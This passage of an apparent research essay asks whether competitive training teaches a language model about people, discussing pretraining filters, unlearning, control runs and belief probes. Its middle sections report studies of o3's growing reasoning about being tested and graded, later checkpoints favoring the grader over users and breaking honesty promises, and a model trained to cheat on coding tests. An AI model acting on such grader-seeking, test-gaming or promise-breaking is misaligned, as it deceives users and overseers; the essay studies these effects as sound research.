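The most detailed measurements of filtering come from *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026), which tried to remove medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while keeping biology. Rathi and Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages. A small classifier marked each token as medical or not, so they could remove single phrases from otherwise non-medical documents. In one version, the model still read the medical tokens but was not trained to predict them. In another, they replaced those tokens with a placeholder.

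The researchers measured how well a filtered model predicted medical text, then estimated how much computation an unfiltered model would need to do equally well. With placeholders, the 1.8-billion-parameter model did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the computation. With whole documents filtered out, the factor was about 30. Developers usually increase the amount of text in step with the model's size, so computation grows roughly with the square of the size, and a 7,000th of the computation corresponds to a model of about 21 million parameters. That is smaller than any model in the main series, so the exact factor probably depends on extending a trend line, but the gap between 7,000 and 30 is much too large for that to explain.

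The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams, and one wrote that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". Their biology scores fell slightly, and their scores in subjects further from medicine did not fall noticeably.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained larger models, with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. They removed documents containing at least two terms from a list related to biological weapons, which made up 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36 per cent in a short final stage. They repeated some of the remaining text to make up the number of tokens. They saw no decline on tests of unrelated knowledge.

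The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by training them for up to 10,000 steps on about 305 million tokens of scientific text on the subject. The models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models given the best available safeguards after pretraining. Training on unrelated encyclopedia articles didn't restore the missing knowledge.

This durability matters for the bargaining experiment because the games are further training. If any further training quickly restored the missing knowledge, the model would appear to have learned from the games what they had only revived. The researchers would also have to keep human material out of everything after pretraining. The usual fine-tuning on conversations would put it back, and so would game prompts that describe an impatient seller or a reckless gambler, so the filtered model would probably have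 to learn the format of the games from examples generated by a program.

A model can also get the missing knowledge from its prompt. The filtered models performed well when O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer before each question. A filtered bargainer might likewise learn a lot from a list of the reviewer's past decisions. The researchers should therefore collect forecasts with and without that list, to separate what the model already knows about reviewers in general from what it infers about this one.

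### Why people are harder to filter than medicine

Other researchers filtered toxic text out of the pretraining data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behavior. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small subset of documents, but fails for broad tendencies that don't require precise knowledge. They offer this guess to explain why the studies conflict, and nobody has tested it directly.

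Knowledge of people is hard to filter out of pretraining text. Some of it is quite precise, such as what a referee expects from a methods section, but it appears in nearly every kind of writing, including novels, forum arguments and even a recipe that recommends hiding the anchovies from guests. A filter that removed all of it would leave source code, tables, proofs and descriptions of rocks. A model pretrained on those could hardly follow a negotiation, so its failure to learn from one would reveal very little about whether competitive training can teach a model about people.

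A language model can learn a surprising amount from small traces of a subject in its training text. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, was trained on English documents that occasionally quoted French, and that researchers could get it to produce basic French. Scattered remarks about what people want would presumably have a similar effect, and they are far more common in English web pages than French phrases are.

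A filter for human material would also make more mistakes than one for medical text. Rathi and Radford's best medical classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11 per cent of tokens, even though most readers can recognize medical text. Two careful readers would probably agree that "insert the catheter" is medical, but they might well disagree about whether a sentence teaches anything about human motives. When Rathi and Radford deliberately flipped some of their classifier's labels, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. Removing more text can make up for poor labels if the model is large enough, but it also lowers performance on everything else.

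Removing text may reduce a model's general ability more than it seems to. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, trained models on samples of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, with and without the filters developers use to keep only good text. On a sample of 670 million tokens, models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better on the unfiltered pages than on any of five filtered versions. Models of at least that size also benefited from extra documents whose words the researchers had shuffled into random order. They suggest this is because "France" and "Paris" still appear together after shuffling.

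Mohri and colleagues project that training on the whole archive would overtake training on one standard filtered version at about 10³⁰ operations, some 2,000 times their estimate for the largest pretraining runs today. Rathi and Radford found that filtering becomes more effective with scale, which does not contradict the projection. They measured how much worse a model gets at the removed subject, while Mohri and colleagues measured how much worse it gets overall.

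These filters removed poor writing rather than a subject, so applying the result to text about people is an inference. They also removed between about half and 98 per cent of the text, so a filter that removes 9 per cent should do much less harm, though one aimed at everything human would remove a share closer to theirs. The shuffling result rules out scrambling the human documents and leaving them in to keep the amount of text the same, because a large enough model would still learn from them which words about people go together.

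A narrower filter is more promising. Researchers could remove only text in which somebody judges another person's work, such as code reviews, referee reports, marked essays and editors' letters. This text is fairly easy to recognize and makes up a limited part of the corpus, so removing it would be much more like removing medical text than removing everything about human nature. The filtered model would know about people but little about reviewing. If it gained as much from bargaining as the unfiltered model, the gain would not depend on having read reviews, though it could still depend on having read other text about people, such as novels.

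### Text about AI systems and their supervisors

Pretraining text also includes writing about AI, such as papers on how people grade a model's answers, articles about AI systems that deceived their testers, and a great deal of science fiction. A model could learn from this that developers may read its written reasoning, or that testers sometimes set traps to see whether it misbehaves, without understanding people in general any better. Rathi and Radford suggest filtering out such material for safety reasons and expect their results to carry over to it.

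Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the closest existing experiment in *Alignment Pretraining*. They pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters that differed only in their text about AI. For one model, a filter removed general discussion of AI along with unfavorable portrayals of intelligent machines, such as HAL 9000 from the film *2001*. The filter flagged 9.3 per cent of the main pretraining text, which the researchers replaced by resampling the rest. Two other models were trained on the unfiltered text plus about 1 per cent of synthetic documents, which described AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

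The test had 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, the model designs its own successor and can make it loyal to its developers' goals or to the model's own. Language models wrote the synthetic documents to match the questions based on articles, but not the questions based on textbooks. These are the percentages of answers in which the base models chose the bad action.

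| Pretraining text | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45 | 40 |
| Text about AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51 | 40 |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9 | 6 |

After fine-tuning, the filtered model averaged 0.48 on seven standard tests of general ability, compared with 0.49 for the unfiltered model. So removing nearly a tenth of the corpus can change how a model predicts AI systems will behave without making it much worse at other things.

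The questions are about how an AI assistant would act, however, not what its supervisor would notice or approve. The study also had no RL stage, and the researchers could do only one pretraining run for each model, so we don't know how much two runs on the same text would differ. After fine-tuning, the model pretrained on extra stories of badly behaved AI chose the bad action less often than the unfiltered model. Later training can therefore reverse a difference between two models, so a difference between two bargainers before the games might not last.

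Removing text about AI supervision should affect only some of the bargainer's forecasts. Without that text, the bargainer should still predict that a reviewer will object to a muddled summary, since human writers get that complaint too. It might not expect the reviewer to check whether its references exist, because human writers seldom invent them and bargaining over prices doesn't teach it to expect that check. If forecasts about invented references improved after the games only in the model that had read about AI supervision, the most likely explanation would be that the games brought out something it had read.

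### Matching the models

Removing text about a subject also changes the training data in other ways, so comparing a filtered model with an unfiltered one does not isolate the effect of removing that subject. The comparison needs a third model, trained with an equal amount of unrelated text removed. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, the filtered model was trained on 453.5 billion different tokens, some of them repeated to reach 500 billion, while the unfiltered model's training text had no such repetition. A third model, with a random 9.3 per cent of the text removed and the gap filled in the same way, would have shown whether the repetition mattered.

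The replacement text should also resemble what it replaces. In one version of their final stage, O'Brien and colleagues used documents that contained the forbidden terms but that a classifier had judged harmless, which kept the amount of scientific writing about the same. Someone who removes novels could replace them with long, varied prose about rivers or the history of bridges, although the bridge histories will still mention some engineers.

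False text is a poor replacement for the removed material. O'Brien and colleagues added deliberately incorrect biology to the final stage, expecting it to reduce the models' knowledge, but it often raised their scores. They suspect that the false documents still made the models familiar enough with biology to exploit weaknesses in the test, where always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent and guessing would score 25. The researchers could check how well a simple program predicts the reviewer's approval from a report's length and layout, and treat any model that does no better as having no knowledge of the reviewer.

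The models should also be about equally able in general, because a model that reasons poorly may learn less from any games. Researchers could use an earlier checkpoint of the unfiltered model that matches the filtered model in mathematics and reading. Rathi and Radford's measure would also help them check whether the filter removed mostly what it was meant to. This would be the case if the filtered model predicted text about people only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/500 of the computation, but predicted mathematics as well as one trained with half. If the fractions were 1/20 and 1/10, the filter would mainly have produced a worse model.

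Here are invented Brier scores for three such models after equal elicitation. The reviewer is the same as before and approves two out of every three pieces of work.

| Pretraining text | Before the games | After the games | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Text about people removed | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Equal amount of other text removed | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.03 |

Removing unrelated text from the pretraining data didn't change the gain from the games, but removing text about people cut it by two-thirds. The model trained without text about people started close to 0.22, the score from knowing only the approval rate, so it had the most room to improve, yet it improved least. Most of the gain therefore probably depended on knowledge from text. The remaining 0.01 could come from a new skill or better general reasoning.

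A difference of 0.02 between two gains is hard to measure. If each model's change per decision has a standard deviation of 0.2, as in the earlier example, and the two models' changes are independent, the researchers would need about 770 decisions for a 95 per cent interval to exclude zero. This accounts only for chance in the choice of decisions. Accounting for chance in pretraining would require several pretraining runs of each model.

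In self-play, a filtered model also faces an opponent that has learned little about people, so it differs from an unfiltered model in both its pretraining text and its opponent. Giving every model the same outside opponent removes the second difference. Training a model with each combination of filter and kind of opponent would show whether competition mattered at all.

### Cheaper substitutes

Each pretraining run by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a chip made for AI training. Smaller models would take less time but might not learn to track false beliefs even with the human material left in, since that ability seems to need both billions of parameters and a great deal of text. Even 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens may be too little. The OLMo 2 models that did better than chance were trained on at least seven times as many tokens, which would take 140,000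 hours or more for each run.

Unlearning trains a finished model to lose a particular kind of knowledge, so researchers don't have to pretrain a new one. One method, RMU, pushes the model's internal activity towards a random pattern when it reads text on the unwanted subject, and is meant to leave the activity unchanged on other text. RMU needs examples of that other text, and Rathi and Radford used books from Project Gutenberg, a free library with many novels. Novels are largely about people, so anyone trying to remove knowledge of people would need different examples.

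The more serious weakness is that the knowledge tends to come back with further training. RMU appeared to remove more medical knowledge from Rathi and Radford's models than filtering did, but fine-tuning on medical text quickly restored it. Their largest model needed about one-thirteenth as many tokens to recover from RMU as from filtering with placeholders. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, which trains the model so that its internal activity on unwanted text no longer resembles the original model's. It did about as well as filtering on the initial tests but quickly failed when the model was trained on encyclopedia articles unrelated to biology.

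That failure would ruin this experiment. Bargaining is further training, so it could restore an unlearned bargainer's old knowledge of people and improve its forecasts even if the games had taught it nothing. The result would look exactly like acquisition. The researchers could give an identical unlearned model unrelated training and subtract whatever recovery they saw, but they couldn't be sure that both kinds of training revived the knowledge equally. Circuit breaking also made models worse at using information in the prompt, so an unlearned bargainer might be unable to learn from the reviewer's record.

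Adding text to a finished base model is probably the better way to save computation. Tice and colleagues pretrained a finished base model on another 1 billion tokens, half of them from synthetic stories of well-behaved AI, and then fine-tuned it. It chose the bad action 15.2 per cent of the time, compared with 13.2 per cent for a model trained on such stories throughout pretraining. A developer could give one copy of a base model half a billion tokens of reviews and another copy the same amount of unrelated text, then train both on the same games. If the copy trained on reviews improved more, knowledge from text would be contributing to the improvement. If both improved equally, the result would be hard to interpret, because the original base model may already have been trained on all the reviews it could use.

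## Control runs that change or remove the opponent

Changing the pretraining text can show whether the bargainer's gain depends on that text, but not whether it depends on bargaining. A model that plays thousands of games also gets a lot of practice at reasoning for reward, and that practice alone might improve its forecasts of the reviewer. To test whether competition caused the gain, researchers have to keep the text the same and repeat the training with a different opponent, or with none.

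### Six runs from one checkpoint

Suppose the bargainer learned by self-play. Its developer goes back to the checkpoint just before the games and trains five more copies, each with the same number of updates and about the same amount of generated text. All six models then forecast the same reviewer's decisions, and the developer puts equal effort into getting good forecasts from each. The table shows, for each copy, what the developer could rule out if it forecast as well as the self-play model.

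| Run | What the model trains on | What an equal gain would rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Single-player tasks | Mathematics, puzzles or code, scored by a program | That the gain needs another player |
| Belief questions | Stories about who knows what, each with one right answer | That the gain needs competition |
| Fixed opponent | Bargaining with a language model that never changes | That the opponent has to improve with the model |
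| Opponent with non-human rules | Bargaining with a program whose rules the developer wrote | That the opponent has to behave like a person |
| Self-play | Bargaining with a copy of itself | Nothing, since this is the run in question |
| Human-like opponent | Bargaining with a model tuned to imitate people's choices | That a more realistic opponent teaches anything extra about people |

The first two runs remove the conversation, the hidden prices and the haggling along with the opponent, so they differ from self-play in several ways at once. A further run could differ less by having the seller play the usual game with the buyer's limit shown in its prompt. The seller would still have to talk and close deals, but would not have to infer the limit. If its reviewer forecasts improve as much as the bargainer's, then inferring the limit was not what helped.

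### Practice without another player

The single-player run tests for a general gain in reasoning. In the GameSmith experiment, worked solutions to ordinary problems improved a small model's reasoning as much as examples of game play did, so a model trained without an opponent could plausibly match the bargainer.

A fair comparison between a self-play run and a single-player run takes more than an equal number of updates. In RL, a model learns from the difference between good and bad attempts, and self-play keeps producing both. A fixed set of mathematics problems gets easier as the model improves, and once the model solves 95 per cent of them it has little left to learn from them. The developer would have to keep replacing solved problems with harder ones, so that the model always succeeds about half the time. Otherwise the single-player run might do worse only because its problems had become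 too easy.

There is some evidence that practice at reasoning helps with questions about minds. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) gave four released reasoning models psychological tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want or intend. One was Claude, whose step-by-step reasoning they could switch off. They also wrote 14 new variations on simple belief stories, altered in ways that had led an older model to answer wrongly. On these, Claude scored a total of 10 points out of 14 with reasoning and 7 without.

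In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, labels it "nike shoes" himself and then reads the label. Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes. When the researchers asked why, it corrected itself. De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning models find the right answer more reliably, not that they have a new kind of theory of mind. On that reading, the training brought out an ability the models already had.

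The comparison is weaker than a control run because switching off Claude's reasoning doesn't undo its RL. The three-point difference therefore measures the effect of writing out the reasoning, not of the training. Claude also scored zero on the same four stories with and without reasoning. Kouwenhoven and colleagues, by contrast, found that training for step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy on the passages about David and the wine. The disagreement may come from the tests, since the wine passages test prediction of the next word, which leaves no room for reasoning. A developer comparing the six runs should therefore collect forecasts both with and without written reasoning.

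### Every run has a scorer

A single-player run has no opponent, but something still scores the model's answers. RL may therefore reinforce reasoning about what the scorer will reward, and a scorer resembles a reviewer much more than a rival bargainer does.

OpenAI's Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) describe this happening in o3, one of the company's reasoning models, in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*. During a stretch of RL meant to improve o3's capabilities, before any safety training, the model was given tests of whether it behaves as its developers intend. It increasingly wrote that this was being tested. The share of attempts in which it did so rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, although the tests were not part of the training. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for deception, had reported the rise with OpenAI in September 2025.

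On tests of capability the share stayed at zero, but a broader habit, which Schoen and Nitishinskaya call metagaming, increased on both kinds of test. Metagaming is any reasoning about how a task is scored or supervised. In one test, where the model gives private answers to a survey and then has to send a copy to a safety board, its reasoning raised the possibility that a "hidden evaluation" would compare the two sets. In another, metagaming became steadily more common while the length of the model's reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase.

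Schoen and Nitishinskaya mention no opponents in the training, only a general effort to improve capabilities. But a developer who saw the same rise during self-play would naturally conclude that playing against opponents had taught the model to think about whoever was judging it. Without a single-player run, a study of competitive training can't separate the effect of opponents from the effect of general capabilities training. The o3 comparison similarly lacks a parallel run. It compares early checkpoints of one run with later ones, so it can't show which tasks, or which way of scoring them, produced the rise.

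A model can also think about a grader without predicting it correctly. Schoen and Nitishinskaya point out that a model can recognize a test and still be wrong about which behavior the test rewards. Over the same stretch of training, o3's rate of misbehavior on the survey test fluctuated but ended close to where it began. Nobody asked the model to forecast its score and then checked the forecast.

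### Acting on beliefs about the grader

In a follow-up, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured whether o3's beliefs about its grader affected what it did. They made two copies of a model and fine-tuned each on about 20 million tokens of invented articles, memos and manuals. In one copy's documents, the grader likes one way of writing a piece of code and users like another, while the other copy's documents swap these preferences. Neither style is better, so if the two copies write different code, the difference shows whose wishes the model follows.

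They repeated this with checkpoints from o3's capabilities training, on 14 coding tests. The later checkpoints sided with the grader more strongly, though the trend varied between tests. As a control, the experiment included pairs of documents that set users against OpenAI's leadership or European law and left out the grader. Behavior on those pairs changed comparatively little over training, so the later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to anything they read in the documents.

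Højmark and colleagues also tested the model's honesty. After it had promised to be honest, they gave it a task that it could complete only by breaking the promise. These are the percentages of attempts in which it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 | 24 |
| Late | 87 | 9 |

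In the same paper, Højmark and colleagues show that training without an opponent can produce a similar change. They tested a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, that had been trained to cheat on coding tests. Its behavior shifted towards the grader's wishes by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

Other work on the o3 run points the same way. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports that the model increasingly favored hints about reward over direct instructions as its capabilities training went on. According to a remark quoted in the comments on that post, reasoning about reward also increased when OpenAI gave safety-trained models more capabilities training, though the company did not study this in depth.

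These results are about using a belief, but forecasting a reviewer also requires forming one. Højmark and colleagues planted the belief about what the grader wanted, much as Xie and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 its opponent's true belief. A bargainer with the same change might act more on its view of the reviewer without that view being more accurate. All this evidence also comes from one company's models, mostly from a single training run, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of coding task they tested.

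Awareness of being tested could also distort the forecasts. A bargainer that recognizes the forecasting questions as a test might answer them more carefully than its base model does. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that studies disagree about how much this awareness changes behavior. One group found that it had little effect on open reasoning models, while another found that it made Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests on one benchmark. The six runs all involve RL, so comparing them with each other is fairer than comparing them with the base model, but the developer should still check how often each model mentions being tested. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that a model may be aware of a test without writing that it is, so this count would be a minimum.

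### Practice on belief questions

RL on questions about people's beliefs tests whether practice at thinking about people is enough without competition. In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind via Reinforcement Learning*, Sarangi and Salam (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this way. They trained one model on each of the seven possible combinations of three sets of stories and conversations, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0.1 for correct formatting.

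The models improved a great deal on the kinds of question they had trained on. After training on Hi-ToM, which has questions such as where Nathan thinks Emma thinks Jack thinks the beans are, a model scored 82.9 per cent, compared with 44.4 for the untrained model with step-by-step reasoning. On OpenToM, which none of the seven models had trained on, they scored between 56.9 and 61.8 per cent, and the untrained model scored 59.2. The gains also mostly disappeared when the question format changed. Models that answered over 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions about a conversation correctly were hardly better than the untrained model at listing which speakers knew a fact.

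The scores were also odd. Questions with more layers of belief should be harder, and they mostly were for the untrained model, but the model trained on one, two and three layers scored higher with each extra layer.

| Layers of belief | Untrained, with reasoning | Trained on one to three layers |
|---|---|---|
| One | 65.8 | 73.3 |
| Two | 48.3 | 77.5 |
| Three | 29.2 | 86.7 |
| Four | 34.2 | 94.2 |

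Sarangi and Salam suspected that the model had found a pattern in how the stories were written. Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, identified a likely one. In the question about the beans, one can ignore Emma and Jack and answer with the place where the beans were when Nathan left the room. This rule gives the right answer to 95 per cent of Hi-ToM questions, and to 99 per cent of those with three or four layers.

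They found such rules by asking a language model to propose them, writing each one as a small program, and checking how often it gave the right answer. A rule counted as a shortcut if it beat guessing by at least 20 percentage points. They also checked whether surface features, such as the length of an option, revealed the answer. All three of Sarangi and Salam's training sets failed the audit, while OpenToM and three others passed.

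Zhong and colleagues then trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on both kinds of data and averaged the results of three runs with different random seeds. Training on ExploreToM, one of the sets with shortcuts, raised the model's score on that set from 62.0 to 94.3 per cent but lowered its score on Hi-ToM from 43.6 to 35.3. Training on OpenToM carried over better.

| Training on OpenToM | Score on ToMATO | Score on ExploreToM |
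|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5 | 62.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the answers | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| RL with written reasoning | 70.4 | 71.0 |

The improvement on ToMATO, a set of conversations that passed the audit, is only 2.9 points. The improvement on ExploreToM is larger, but a shortcut can earn a high score there, so it is weaker evidence of real understanding than it appears. Better evidence comes from a test in which the researchers made small edits to the stories that changed the right answer, such as replacing "like" with "dislike". After these edits, the RL model's accuracy on OpenToM fell by 7.9 points and the supervised model's by 17.1.

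Zhong and colleagues also took the RL model's written reasoning, removed the final answer and gave the rest to the untrained model along with the question. The untrained model's score on OpenToM rose from 46.4 to 74.7 per cent. It could evidently use reasoning that it didn't produce by itself, as elicitation or composition would predict. Some of the rise may have come from copying, though, because reasoning often reveals its conclusion before the final answer.

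Both studies can be right, because training on flawed questions teaches a model to exploit the flaws, while training on better ones teaches something that carries over modestly to other questions about beliefs. Neither study tested forecasts of a real person's decisions. The developer's belief-question run should use audited questions, since a run that learned only a shortcut would make competition look better by comparison than it is. The bargaining games need the same audit, because always asking for one good price may also be a shortcut.

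### Opponents that differ in one respect

The other three control runs keep the bargaining but change the opponent. Training against a fixed opponent tests whether the opponent has to adapt. Liu and colleagues found that self-play improved reasoning more than training against fixed opponents did, but they measured reasoning and wins, not forecasts of people. For the reviewer question, the fixed opponent should be about as strong as the model is at the start of training, or the run will also differ from self-play in difficulty.

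For the run with non-human rules, the developer could program a buyer that raises its limit by a dollar after every third offer and refuses any price ending in a seven. Novels and letters of complaint wouldn't help a seller work out these rules, so the elicitation account predicts that this run will barely improve the reviewer forecasts, while the acquisition account predicts that it will help.

A poor result here could also mean that the model never learned to predict the programmed buyer. In the hide-and-seek study, payoffs rose while forecasts stayed worse than a constant guess. The developer wrote the buyer's rules and so knows the true chance that it will accept each price, which makes it possible to check the model's forecasts of the buyer before testing whether they carry over to the reviewer.

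A poor result from self-play wouldn't settle the question either. *Stratagem* argues that a reward based only on winning cannot identify reasoning that would be useful elsewhere, so competition with a more informative reward might still help.

A human-like opponent is the hardest to build. Telling a copy of the model to act like an impatient buyer produces only the model's own idea of impatience. A model fine-tuned on records of human choices, as in Oh and Gobet's work, would be more realistic. But their fine-tuning on some kinds of choice carried over poorly to others, so the developer would want records of people bargaining. Real people would be better still, but few developers could afford to pay them for thousands of games.

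If the human-like opponent helped more than a copy of the model did, the model might have learned about people just by reading what the opponent wrote. To check this, the developer could save the transcripts of those games and train another copy of the checkpoint to predict the opponent's next message, without playing. If this copy forecast the reviewer as well as the model that played, the benefit would have come from the human records behind the opponent, not from competing.

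### Repeats and doses

One run of each kind isn't enough, because RL runs that differ only in their random seed can produce very different results. Bansal and colleagues saw RL fail on some seeds and reported the ones that worked. That is reasonable for showing that a gain is possible, but it would invalidate a comparison between kinds of training. With five seeds for each of the six kinds, the developer would need 30 runs and should report all of them.

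The developer should also measure the forecasts at several points during training and plot them against the amount of training. When Sarangi and Salam did this for belief questions, accuracy on the kinds of question in the training data kept rising over ten passes through the data, while accuracy on other kinds stayed flat or fell. A single measurement at the end would have shown the failure, but not that longer training was unlikely to fix it.

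A curve from one run mixes the effect of competition with that of more RL of any kind. To separate them, the developer could fix the total at, say, 1,000 updates, vary how many come from bargaining, and use single-player tasks for the rest. The Brier scores in this table are invented.

| Share of updates from bargaining | If competition is responsible | If any RL will do |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.15 |
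| A quarter | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Half | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| All | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Real curves would be noisier, and their shape could mislead. Elicitation might need only a few games, and the score would then drop to 0.15 at a quarter and stay there. Competition would still have caused the drop, although more of it would bring no further gain.

### Two texts and two kinds of training

The developer can combine these runs with the filtering experiment by training one model on normal text and another on text with the material about people removed. The developer then trains one copy of each model on single-player tasks and another by bargaining against the same outside opponent. Here are invented Brier scores for the four models. This time the reviewer approves half of the work, so a model that always answers 0.5 scores 0.25.

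| Pretraining text | Without competition | With competition | Gain from competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Text about people removed | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.01 |

The interaction is the difference between the two gains, which here is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04. If bargaining taught a skill that did not depend on text about people, both models would gain about 0.05 and the interaction would be near zero. If the whole gain depended on that text, the filtered model would gain nothing and the interaction would be 0.05. By this measure, about four-fifths of the gain from competition depended on what the model had read about people.

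That still doesn't show that the model already had the skill. Bargaining could have taught it a new way to infer what somebody wants, which it could apply to a reviewer only with ordinary knowledge of people. The filtered model would then learn the method but lack the knowledge to apply it, and the table would look the same. The run with non-human rules would help distinguish these explanations, because a model should also be able to learn a new method of inference from a program.

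The interaction also depends on how the developer measures improvement. One measure is the share of the constant answer's 0.25 error that each model removes. With normal text, the share is 20 per cent without competition and 40 per cent with it. With filtered text, it is 4 per cent and 8 per cent. Competition doubled the share in both cases, so by this measure there is no interaction. Competition could have multiplied whatever the model already knew, as elicitation would, but better general reasoning might do the same. Højmark and colleagues faced a related problem, since a rate already near 0 or 100 per cent can't move much further, so they compared odds instead of percentages. The developer should choose the measure before seeing the results.

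Chance matters more here than in a simple comparison because the interaction combines four scores. If a model's score typically varies by 0.01 from one seed to another, the interaction varies by √4 × 0.01 = 0.02. With one run of each kind, the 95 per cent interval for an interaction of 0.04 would run from about 0.001 to 0.079, and with five runs of each, from about 0.022 to 0.058. These intervals cover only chance in the later training, because all the runs on one kind of text start from the same pretrained model.

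A missing control would be most misleading in the first column. Suppose the model with normal text scored 0.22 before either kind of later training. A developer who skipped the single-player run would compare 0.22 with 0.15 and attribute a gain of 0.07 to competition, even though 0.02 of it came from RL without an opponent. If RL on belief questions brought the same model to 0.17, only 0.02 of the gain could be attributed to competition itself.

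Finally, the developer should have all four models forecast something unrelated to people, such as whether a piece of code will pass its tests. If the filtered model gains less on this task too, the filter has probably made it worse at learning from any training, and the 0.04 is weak evidence about its knowledge of people.

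## Reading internal representations before and after training

Elicitation tests and control runs evaluate a model by its forecasts, but a poor forecast doesn't show whether the base model had no view of the reviewer or had one and didn't use it. A developer with access to the model's internal numbers can look for that view directly. If the base model already keeps track of what the reviewer believes, the games probably didn't teach it to.

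### A probe for the reviewer's beliefs

As a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a fact about the text from those numbers alone.

The developer could build one for the invented bargainer by writing scenes in which a report's total changes at noon from $4,100 to $4,700. In half, the reviewer has read the corrected report, and in the other half only the morning draft. Each scene ends with a statement of the total that may or may not match the reviewer's belief.

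| Reviewer has read | Statement | True for the reviewer? | True in fact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning draft | The total is $4,100 | Yes | No |
| Morning draft | The total is $4,700 | No | Yes |
| Corrected report | The total is $4,100 | No | No |
| Corrected report | The total is $4,700 | Yes | Yes |

The developer runs the base model on several hundred such scenes, about many different reports, and saves one layer's activations at the last token of each. Logistic regression then fits a probe to these activations, using the labels in the third column. The probe's score for a scene is w·x + b, where x is the list of activations, w is a list of fitted weights, one per activation, and b is a constant. The probability is 1/(1 + e^(−score)), so a score of 2 gives 0.88. The developer tests the probe on scenes about reports that were not used to fit it.

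Next, the developer runs the bargainer on the same scenes and applies the probe with the same w and b. If the probe still works, the bargainer stores the reviewer's belief in much the same form as its base model. The developer then fits a new probe to the bargainer and tests it on the base model.

Researchers can also use the weights w to change what a model does. Adding a multiple of w to the activations while the model runs moves them towards "true for the reviewer". If the forecasts change to match, the model's behavior depends on that direction.

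The explanations predict different results when the developer compares prompts that simply request a forecast with prompts that first ask what the reviewer thinks. The entries below follow from the definitions, and nobody has tested them.

| Explanation | Base model, forecast only | Base model, asked about the reviewer first | Base-model probe applied to the bargainer | Pushing the base model along the direction |
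|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | Probe works | Probe works | Works | Improves forecasts |
| Composition | Probe fails | Probe works | Works, even on the forecast-only prompt | Improves forecasts |
| Acquisition | Probe fails | Probe fails | Fails, though a probe fitted to the bargainer works | Little effect |

The last entry has an exception. If the base model lacked only the ability to infer the reviewer's belief, supplying a belief might help it a great deal, as it helped GPT-5.4 in hide-and-seek. A general gain in reasoning would not imply any particular change in the probe's results.

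No published study seems to have run this comparison for reviewers, with or without competitive training. The evidence comes from studies that each did part of it.

### What one character believes

The scenes copy a design by Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor either sees the swap or doesn't, and the text ends with a statement about what the pitcher contains. Zhu and colleagues gave such texts to Mistral-7B-Instruct, a chat model, and fitted a separate probe to each attention head (a component that moves information between tokens). Probes on many heads accurately predicted whether the statement was true. Most of the probes did no better than chance at predicting whether it matched Noor's belief, but those on a group of heads in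 the middle layers were more than 80 per cent accurate.

Next they pushed the most informative attention heads towards "true for the character but false in fact" and asked the models what the character believed. These are the percentages of correct answers for Mistral and a DeepSeek chat model of the same size.

| Model | Push | Character is right | Character is mistaken | Both versions of a story |
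|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | None | 95 | 33 | 31 |
| Mistral | Random direction | 97 | 33 | 32 |
| Mistral | Belief direction | 85 | 66 | 58 |
| DeepSeek | None | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| DeepSeek | Random direction | 72 | 49 | 40 |
| DeepSeek | Belief direction | 63 | 74 | 38 |

The result for Mistral is strong evidence that the model can use this information, since it got both versions right nearly twice as often. The evidence for DeepSeek is much weaker. It improved by 27 points when the character was mistaken, but it got both versions right no more often than with a random push. Most of the change could be a bias towards answering that people are mistaken, like the one Kouwenhoven and colleagues created by adding the activity that goes with "thinks".

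The direction found with questions about beliefs also helped somewhat with questions about what the character would do next, which are closer to forecasting a reviewer's decision. Mistral answered both versions of these questions correctly 33 per cent of the time, up from 26 per cent.

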